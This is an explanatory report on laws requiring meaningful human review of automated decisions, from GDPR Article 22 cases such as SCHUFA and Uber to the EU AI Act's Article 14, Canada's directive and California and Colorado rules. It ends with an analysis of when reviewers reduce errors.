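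In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance saying that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports. An organisation that never overrules its software would therefore need to explain why. But a low rate of overruling is not clear evidence of poor review, because a careful reviewer of very accurate software would also seldom disagree with it.

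*Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London public technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two functions of human review in this law. Meaningful review before a decision can take it outside the rules on solely automated decisions. After a solely automated decision, human review is a safeguard that the organisation owes to the person affected. Offering this later review does not take the original decision outside the rules. For example, if software alone closes an account on Monday, the decision is still solely automated even if a person would have reviewed it on request on Thursday.

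*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the mathematics of computation to distinguish between a person who only monitors a system, one who acts once at the end, and one who exchanges questions and answers with it throughout. It argues that British and European law focuses on some of these arrangements, which may not always produce the results lawmakers want. A loan officer who can ask what the score would be with a corrected income is more likely to find an error than one who can only approve or reject a final score.

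### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, so each can say that the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused credit to a person identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete any that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only gave lenders information and that they made the decisions.

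OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse. The commissioner took no further action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract.

The Court considered the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The third condition concerned the effect on OQ, and the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

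The Court also reasoned that, on SCHUFA's reading, only the lender would have made a decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would not have owed OQ an explanation of an automated decision. The ruling settled an older argument about whether people must invoke Article 22 before it protects them. The Court treated the article as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone complains.

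An employee's signature on a lender's refusal no longer protects the agency that supplied the score. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's usual threshold and a loan officer refuses 196 of them after looking only at the score. The officer formally issues the refusals, but the agency has in effect decided them. If the officer instead compares payslips and rents and lends to 60 of the 200, the agency has a much better argument that its score was only one piece of evidence.

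The refusal rate alone would not settle such a case, because an officer who worked entirely from payslips might refuse the same 196 applicants without using the score. A court would need to know what the officer looked at. The Court of Justice gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. This is awkward for an agency, because whether its scores count as decisions depends on how its customers use them.

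An agency also cannot easily use the exceptions, because it usually has no contract with the loan applicant and the Court expressed serious doubts about the German law that was supposed to authorise scoring. The ruling still allows credit scores, but those that lenders follow closely need a valid exception and safeguards.

It also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If a contractor flagged households for the benefits office, and caseworkers suspended benefits for nearly all of them, the contractor's flag itself might count as the decision. If the office ran the software itself, a court could reach a similar result more simply by finding that the caseworkers' review was only token.

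The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In February 2025 the Court ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that such a person can require an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

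National authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other cases. PPC Land lists an Austrian ruling in September 2025 against automated credit indicators, and a Berlin court's decision in August 2026 to uphold an order against a solar company that automatically checked customers' credit before visiting them.

### The Uber drivers

The largest Article 22 case began when 171 French Uber drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. In 2020 the Ligue complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases.

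On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. It had found that software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involvement between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's account differs from the regulator's on an important point, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

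| Reason for deactivation | What the Dutch authority found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Software suspended the accounts temporarily | These suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent closure |
| Low customer ratings | Software suspended accounts temporarily and closed some permanently | Uber never automated permanent closures |

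The two sides may mean different things by human review of temporary suspensions. Uber says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, while CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Both statements could be true if employees looked at cases only after the software had acted. They cannot both be true of the permanent closures, and records of who closed each account would be the best evidence of which is right.

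Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that the regulator treated even a short suspension as a significant effect under Article 22, because a driver without an account cannot work. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22 does not always require this, since a company with a valid exception may let software decide first and provide a human reviewer afterwards.

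Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to more than €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year and one reason, and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The GDPR also ties its maximum fines to turnover so that a penalty will matter to a large company. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, less than half the maximum.

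Uber has appealed, and by 8 October no court had given a final judgment, so a court could still reduce or annul the fine. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were being challenged.

The regulator found no human involvement at all, so the fine does not show how much would have been enough. A separate Dutch case addressed that question. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated each case. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had no chance to give their side to the people who had supposedly made the decisions. An employer who wants to rely on human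 review therefore has to keep evidence of what the reviewers did.

### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, deals more directly with cases like Uber's. It covers people who get work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equal harm, "shall be taken by a human being". This requirement has no exception for contracts or consent, and it omits the word "solely", which weakened the French rule in 1978.

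A platform could satisfy that sentence alone by paying somebody to click "confirm". Other duties make this harder:

- The people who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so.
- The platform must give the worker written reasons for suspending or closing an account, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
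- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, with their representatives taking part.

The protection for reviewers is unusual and sensible. An employee who reinstates many suspended drivers may look slow or lenient to a manager. If they can be fired for it, their formal authority is of little use, however well they understand the software.

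In the Uber case, the directive would require a person to decide on every suspension, including a brief one for suspected fraud. A dishonest driver could therefore keep working until somebody looks at the case. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs a person on duty who can suspend the driver at once. That is an ordinary staffing expense for a large platform, but a small one may find it harder.

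Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It does not apply to Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. How well it protects workers will depend on how each country enforces it.

### Britain reverses the default

After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. An organisation may now generally leave a significant decision to software if it provides safeguards, whereas the EU rule forbids this unless an exception applies.

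Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets ministers specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, which cases count as meaningful involvement.

Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C sets out safeguards for both these decisions and all the others. The organisation must tell people what decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

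| Decision that software makes alone | EU | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a loan because of someone's payment history | The bank needs a contract that makes automation necessary, a law or explicit consent | The bank may do it with safeguards |
| An employer rejects an applicant for a low test score | The same rule applies, and a small employer will struggle to show necessity | The employer may do it with safeguards |
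| An insurer refuses cover because of health records | The insurer needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions apply |
| A benefits office suspends a payment | The office needs a law that authorises it and contains safeguards | The office may do it with safeguards if it has a lawful basis for using the data |

Article 22C of the British text gives more protection than the European rule in one respect. Its safeguards expressly include human intervention for every solely automated significant decision, so they cover a family that loses its benefits as well as a borrower.

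In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative MPs recommended abolishing Article 22 because they thought it made using AI burdensome and impractical for companies. After a consultation, the government decided in 2022 to keep people's right to safeguards but drop the general prohibition. The Labour government elected in 2024 adopted much the same plan. Supporters of the plan argued that uncertainty about when organisations could automate decisions had discouraged useful systems, and that people would keep the protections they needed.

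The change may also make employers less likely to describe a token reviewer as a decision-maker. Under the old rule, employers without a valid exception had a reason to do this. Now they can admit that software decides and provide a proper appeal instead. But they still have some incentive to pretend, because they can avoid the safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

Many employers may not know whether their recruitment decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automated their recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to give a reliable national rate. But an employer who wrongly believes that a person is deciding will not offer applicants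 the safeguards required under either version of the law.

The main drawback of the British approach is that human involvement comes after the decision instead of before it, and the affected person has to ask for it. Research by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. Huq's worry that who appeals might depend more on education and wealth than on the merits of the case also applies here. Later review can work well when a bank can reopen a loan application, but it works less well for a family whose benefits have already stopped.

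Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections. That overstates the change, because the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data remain, but the Act removed the general prohibition, which had protected even people who never complained.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee thought that merely having a human in the loop was not enough. As Crick explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), it wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser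 writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

Independence is the most demanding part of this, because a reviewer who has seen the software's score can no longer assess the case without knowing it. The benefits office's weekly sample of blind assessments avoids this problem, but assessing every case that way would use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

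The government had two months to respond to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline. The committee's proposals therefore have no legal force, and Articles 22A to 22D remain as Parliament passed them.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission has proposed a smaller change in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

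Turning the right into a list of conditions would change little by itself, because the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The sentence about contracts matters more. At present, someone challenging an automated refusal can argue that automation was unnecessary because an employee could have handled the application. The amendment would remove much of that argument, though the company would still have to offer the applicant human intervention afterwards. PPC Land suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under this text. Uber might have had a better defence for its automated suspensions, but the change would not have affected the finding that it had not properly informed drivers.

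National governments were less enthusiastic. A compromise text that circulated among them in the Council in February 2026 appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the changes. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, by the count of GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Council and the Parliament must agree on a final text before any of it becomes law, and until then the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies.

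## Laws that specify what the human must be able to do, 2019 to 2027

Under Article 22, judges and regulators usually don't ask what a reviewer could do until somebody complains. Since 2019 some governments have tried to settle the question in advance. Canada began by specifying which decisions a person must make. The European Union then listed what the person must be able to understand, override and stop. In November 2026 Colorado adopted rules on how a company can show that a person really reviewed a decision.

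### Canada's impact levels

The Canadian government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It covers federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the people it will affect. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels.

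| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no effect, brief and reversible | The software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The software |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

If the imaginary benefits office were a Canadian federal department, its managers might argue for level II, since the office can restart a payment and pay the arrears. A claimant's lawyer would argue for level III, because a family evicted in the meantime does not get its home back. So whether a person has to make the decision depends on which effects the office counts.

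A score above 50% of the available risk points puts a system at level III. But a department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, such as consultation and ways to override the system, may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scored 55% would then drop to level II, and the software could decide alone. The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, though it is odd that safeguards can remove the person from the decision, because a wrongful suspension harms the family just as much.

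At level III, staff must also complete training on the system. But the directive's main rule concerns who makes the decision, and a caseworker who signs two hundred suspensions a day still formally counts as the decision-maker.

### The 2019 guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in the same month. The guidelines made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and described three arrangements: a human in the loop, on the loop, or "in command", meaning able to oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. The group thought it was often neither possible nor desirable for a person to be able to intervene in every decision. It also proposed that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

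The guidelines were voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, including software used to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits. Its article on oversight uses none of the three labels and has a different aim. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that the guidelines connected oversight with human autonomy, whereas the Act's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose is much closer to the engineers' reason for keeping a person involved than to the French lawmakers' in 1978.

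### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is mostly about the provider.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 sets the aim of that oversight and extends it to misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A supplier of benefits software can foresee that a busy office will approve flags in bulk, so it cannot design only for reviewers who have time to read each one carefully.

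Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a screen that shows the original payroll record is built in, but only the office can limit how many flags one caseworker handles in a day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The table applies it to the benefits office.

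| The overseer must be able to | What the software's supplier might provide | How the office could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Error rates, including for people who have just moved house, and monthly counts of flags | Nobody has time to read the counts |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training that uses real examples of wrong flags | Staff take the course once and never see another wrong flag |
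| Interpret its output correctly | The reason for each flag, and an explanation that a score of 94 doesn't mean a 94% chance of overpayment | Managers tell staff to suspend everyone above 90 |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to dismiss any flag without asking the supplier | Staff who dismiss many flags get poor appraisals |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | A stop control that leaves all payments running | Only one manager has access, and that manager is on leave |

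The last ability is harder to interpret for office software. A robot arm is usually in a safe state when it stops moving. But if the benefits software stopped halfway through the night's work and left payments frozen, thousands of households would go without money, so its safe state is one in which payments continue.

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The list does not require a person to approve each decision. The office could therefore schedule suspensions for five o'clock and let a supervisor strike names off, as long as the supervision was effective. Supervision by the person with 900 names is hard to call effective, but the article sets no minimum time.

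Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. If each guard wrongly confirms one in five false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only one in twenty-five. If the second guard simply follows the first, both will confirm one in five. Linda Skitka's results for pairs of student co-pilots suggest a rate nearer one in five unless the stadium keeps the guards apart, although the students also had other work to do. The Act's preamble suggests that automatic logs of each person's check could be enough, but a log would not show whether the second guard already knew the first one's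 answer.

The double check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception can remove the second check in settings where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

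In the benefits office, these duties fall on the manager who writes the staff rota. A supervisor who has never assessed a claim would lack the required competence, and one who needs a director's signature to dismiss a flag would probably lack the required authority. "Support" is the vaguest of the four requirements, but it is the best argument for more staff when one person faces 900 names.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid as the running examples in its non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide lists "forced error" among its awareness measures. In a benefits office, that could mean planting wrong flags in the queue to see whether staff catch them. The office would learn far more from such a test than from a certificate of training.

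The Act may not apply to some benefits software, because it covers AI systems and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the office's program just compares two figures and flags any difference over €50, it may not count as AI. The GDPR would still apply, because Article 22 is about automated decisions whatever technology produces them.

### One bias by name

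The second item in Article 14's list names automation bias, a concept from the cockpit experiments that now appears in a law about decisions on people. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act already contained the phrase "automation bias", but Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why. They quote a European Parliament opinion that referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Lisanne Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983. The final preamble omits the opinion's explanation. The drafters took the term from psychology but left no record of which findings they relied on.

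Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14's choice of bias looks arbitrary. People who oversee software may also look for evidence that confirms a first impression, or distrust an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake. A caseworker with that distrust would dismiss correct flags, but Article 14 does not mention this bias.

Their more serious complaint is that requiring the overseer to be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias treats it as mainly a private failing that an alert person could resist. The design of the screen, the workload and the pressure to finish also cause it. In Skitka's experiment, training about these errors made students less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the computer had missed.

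They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises when the deployer uses the system, after the provider's work is done. The deployer's staff may not have time to heed even an excellent warning.

The Act partly addresses this, because provider and deployer share responsibility for oversight as a whole. Paragraph 1 requires a system that people can oversee *effectively*, so a warning alone is not enough, and Article 26 requires the deployer to support its overseers. An authority could argue that a provider breaks the first duty by designing software for approving flags fifty at a time, and that a deployer breaks the second by setting an impossible quota. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to reduce automation bias itself. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the split between provider and deployer, and add that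 the Act does not address how oversight should be organised or how long it should last.

Enforcement would be difficult even with a clearer duty. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, an authority has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In the benefits office, it can often find out by checking whether a payroll record belongs to the claimant. For a rejected job applicant, there may be no correct answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and to hold both parties accountable.

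### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as public benefits, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

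The standards are meant to turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can check. The main European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development in December 2025, when AESIA last revised its guide. The international standards body ISO was also working on guidelines for human oversight. Once the EU has officially published a reference to a European standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The people drafting the standard may therefore have more influence over what a human overseer can do than the legislators who wrote the article.

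### California's three-part test

American states have mostly started from the decision rather than the design of the system. California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three things a reviewer must do or have for the involvement to count:

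1. Know how to interpret and use the output.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition is the hardest to meet because it concerns what the reviewer did. Skitka's students knew how to read their computer aid and were free to ignore it, so they roughly met the first and third conditions. Those who followed a wrong instruction without checking the gauges would have failed the second. The test sets no minimum review time, although a reviewer can analyse very little in 20 seconds.

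A business that passes the test is exempt from these rules. One that fails must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology and what part any human plays. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Exceptions include one for some hiring tools that work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They do not cover decisions about public benefits, so a Californian benefits office would not have to follow them.

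As under Article 22, a business can avoid the notice and the appeal by claiming that a person was really involved.

### Corroboration before dismissal

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, closes part of that gap for workers. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must first have a human reviewer corroborate its output with supporting information. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on law firms' summaries of the law, lists managers' evaluations, personnel records, samples of work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses as such information. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

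The worker then receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, complaining that its notification requirements were unfocused. Unlike the new law, which requires notice only afterwards, SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about such systems in advance.

The corroboration rule might change practices like those at Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings or terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers and fired about 300 for inefficiency in a little over a year.

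SmarterArticles considers the power to override close to what SB 947 now requires, but the two differ when the human is busy. A dismissal goes ahead if a supervisor only has the power to override it, but has to wait if a reviewer must corroborate it, as SB 947 requires. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a switch and the reviewer is a gate.

The law may still be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a system records a packer as idle for 95 minutes, and the reviewer finds two earlier warnings for idleness in the personnel file. If the same system produced those warnings using data from the same faulty scanner, the reviewer has only checked the system against itself, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did. Asking the packer, or a colleague who saw the scanner fail, would provide an independent check. The law's value will depend heavily on whether regulators insist on evidence from outside the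 system.

The word "primarily" is also open to dispute. An employer who gave equal weight to a score and a manager's opinion could claim that it had no duty to corroborate the score. The penalties are modest, at up to $500 per violation, so an employer that broke the law once in each of 300 dismissals would owe at most $150,000. Workers cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

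### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* can apply even when software does not make the decision alone. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people or narrowing the options. A tool that hides the lowest-ranked applicants from a recruiter can therefore be covered, even though the recruiter chooses freely among those who remain.

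When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the part the technology played. The person can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the output and its limits. The reviewer must not default to the system's output, a rule that comes close to making automation bias a breach of the law, though the law doesn't use the term. But the organisation has to offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", so a company may refuse if it can show that reviewing a cheap transaction would cost too much.

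It is unclear whether the law would apply to the benefits office. The law covers public benefits, including decisions on eligibility and renewal, but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A Colorado office could argue that its flagging software is a fraud control and therefore falls outside the law. A claimant could answer that stopping a payment is a decision about eligibility, whatever the office calls the software that prompted it.

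#### When the reviewer has seen the score

Nearly every employer says that a person makes the final choice, so the state's lawyers mainly had to decide when a score had influenced that person. The legislature had authorised the attorney general to create presumptions for deciding this. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two draft standards. Both presumed influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the individual and the decision matched it, but they differed in how a company could escape the presumption.

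| | First draft standard | Second draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if | Its effect was trifling or incidental | Other factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that helps the company | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or followed a documented cut-off | The decision-maker independently analysed other substantial information that supported the result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

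In the view of the law blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find the second standard easier to meet. The first fits the psychology better, because someone who sees a score of 31 before reading an application may read the application less generously without noticing. Writing down a view before seeing the score rules out copying it.

Business groups wanted a narrower rule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) urged the department, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to limit the presumption to the wording of the statute. He also asked for at least a year to comply. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected, with some justification, that this promise would not bind anyone later.

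The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. In Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a writer on recruitment quotes the main provisions. The state presumes material influence if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut this, the organisation needs evidence about whoever decided:

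- They independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review, and knew the subject well enough.

Evidence that the organisation decided against the output also helps. The list follows the second draft fairly closely, but it adds time as a factor, which is valuable. A recruiter who reviews 300 applications in two hours has 24 seconds for each, which the employer would struggle to call reasonable. Neither Article 14 nor California's three-part test explicitly mentions time.

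In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered, because the manager saw them while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, says that claiming a human made the final decision is not enough by itself to rebut the presumption.

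When someone requests a review after a decision, the rules require the organisation to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and they bar AI from assisting. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

The presumption may go untested for some time. On 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. The AI company xAI has challenged the law, and a court order blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge decides. Only the attorney general can enforce the law and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that it can still fix.

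### Who has to prove that the review was real

These laws differ most when nobody can say what the reviewer did, for example when an employee saw a low score before the organisation turned someone down, and the organisation kept no record of what else the employee looked at.

| Law | Who has to show what | Likely result without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department must assess the system, publish the result and follow the rules for its level | A person formally made the decision, so a challenger would have to find some other fault |
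| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied | The organisation is in trouble, as Uber was in the Amsterdam appeal of 2023 |
| EU AI Act | The provider must demonstrate that people can oversee the system, and the deployer must assign suitable people | An authority can examine the design, the staffing and any logs, but cannot presume that this reviewer followed the score |
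| California's privacy rules | The business first judges for itself whether a human was involved, and the agency would normally have to prove otherwise | The business has the advantage |
| California's SB 947 | The employer must corroborate the output before using it, and enforcers would normally have to prove that it did not | The employer will find it hard to name its supporting information |
| Colorado | The state has to show that the organisation reviewed the score, and the organisation has to rebut the presumption | The law applies to the decision |

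EU law presumes that a provider's design complies if it follows an official standard, whereas Colorado law presumes against an employer on a decision if its recruiter looked at a score. Colorado's approach is better suited to detecting a token reviewer, because only the employer knows how long the recruiter spent and which documents were open.

An employer that cannot rebut Colorado's presumption faces much lighter consequences than Uber did. The presumption settles only whether the law covers the decision, not whether the employer discriminated or did anything else wrong. The employer must then give the applicant an explanation and, where reasonable, a review by a person. Many employers may find it cheaper to do this for every applicant than to document every recruiter's reasoning, and applicants would probably benefit more from it than from records showing that a person had considered them.

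Employers that want to rebut the presumption will be tempted to add a box for recruiters to tick, confirming that they considered the whole application. A ticked box is weak evidence, because a recruiter may sincerely but wrongly remember reading a CV, just as the airline pilots wrongly remembered signs of an engine fire. A log of which documents the recruiter opened would be more reliable, but the employer would have to monitor its recruiters about as closely as Amazon monitored its packers.

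## Tests of human review in courts, agencies and clinics, 2015 to 2026

Colorado's rules test whether a person really reviewed a decision, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act tests whether a person would be able to, but neither tests whether review improves decisions. Lawmakers who require review to prevent mistakes assume that reviewers catch more of the machine's errors than they add. Over the past decade, researchers have tested that assumption on real decisions and in experiments.

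### When review reduces errors

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 150 errors. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190. The agency ends up with 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than if it had followed the software every time.

This reviewer accepts 98% of the correct recommendations, which sounds careful. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds up. Review reduces the number of errors only if

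pc > (1 − p)w

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. With the rates above, review reduces errors only if more than 6.25% of the recommendations are wrong. As the software improves, the reviewer must therefore improve too for review to remain useful. If the supplier improves the software until only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer raises the number of errors from 100 to 268.

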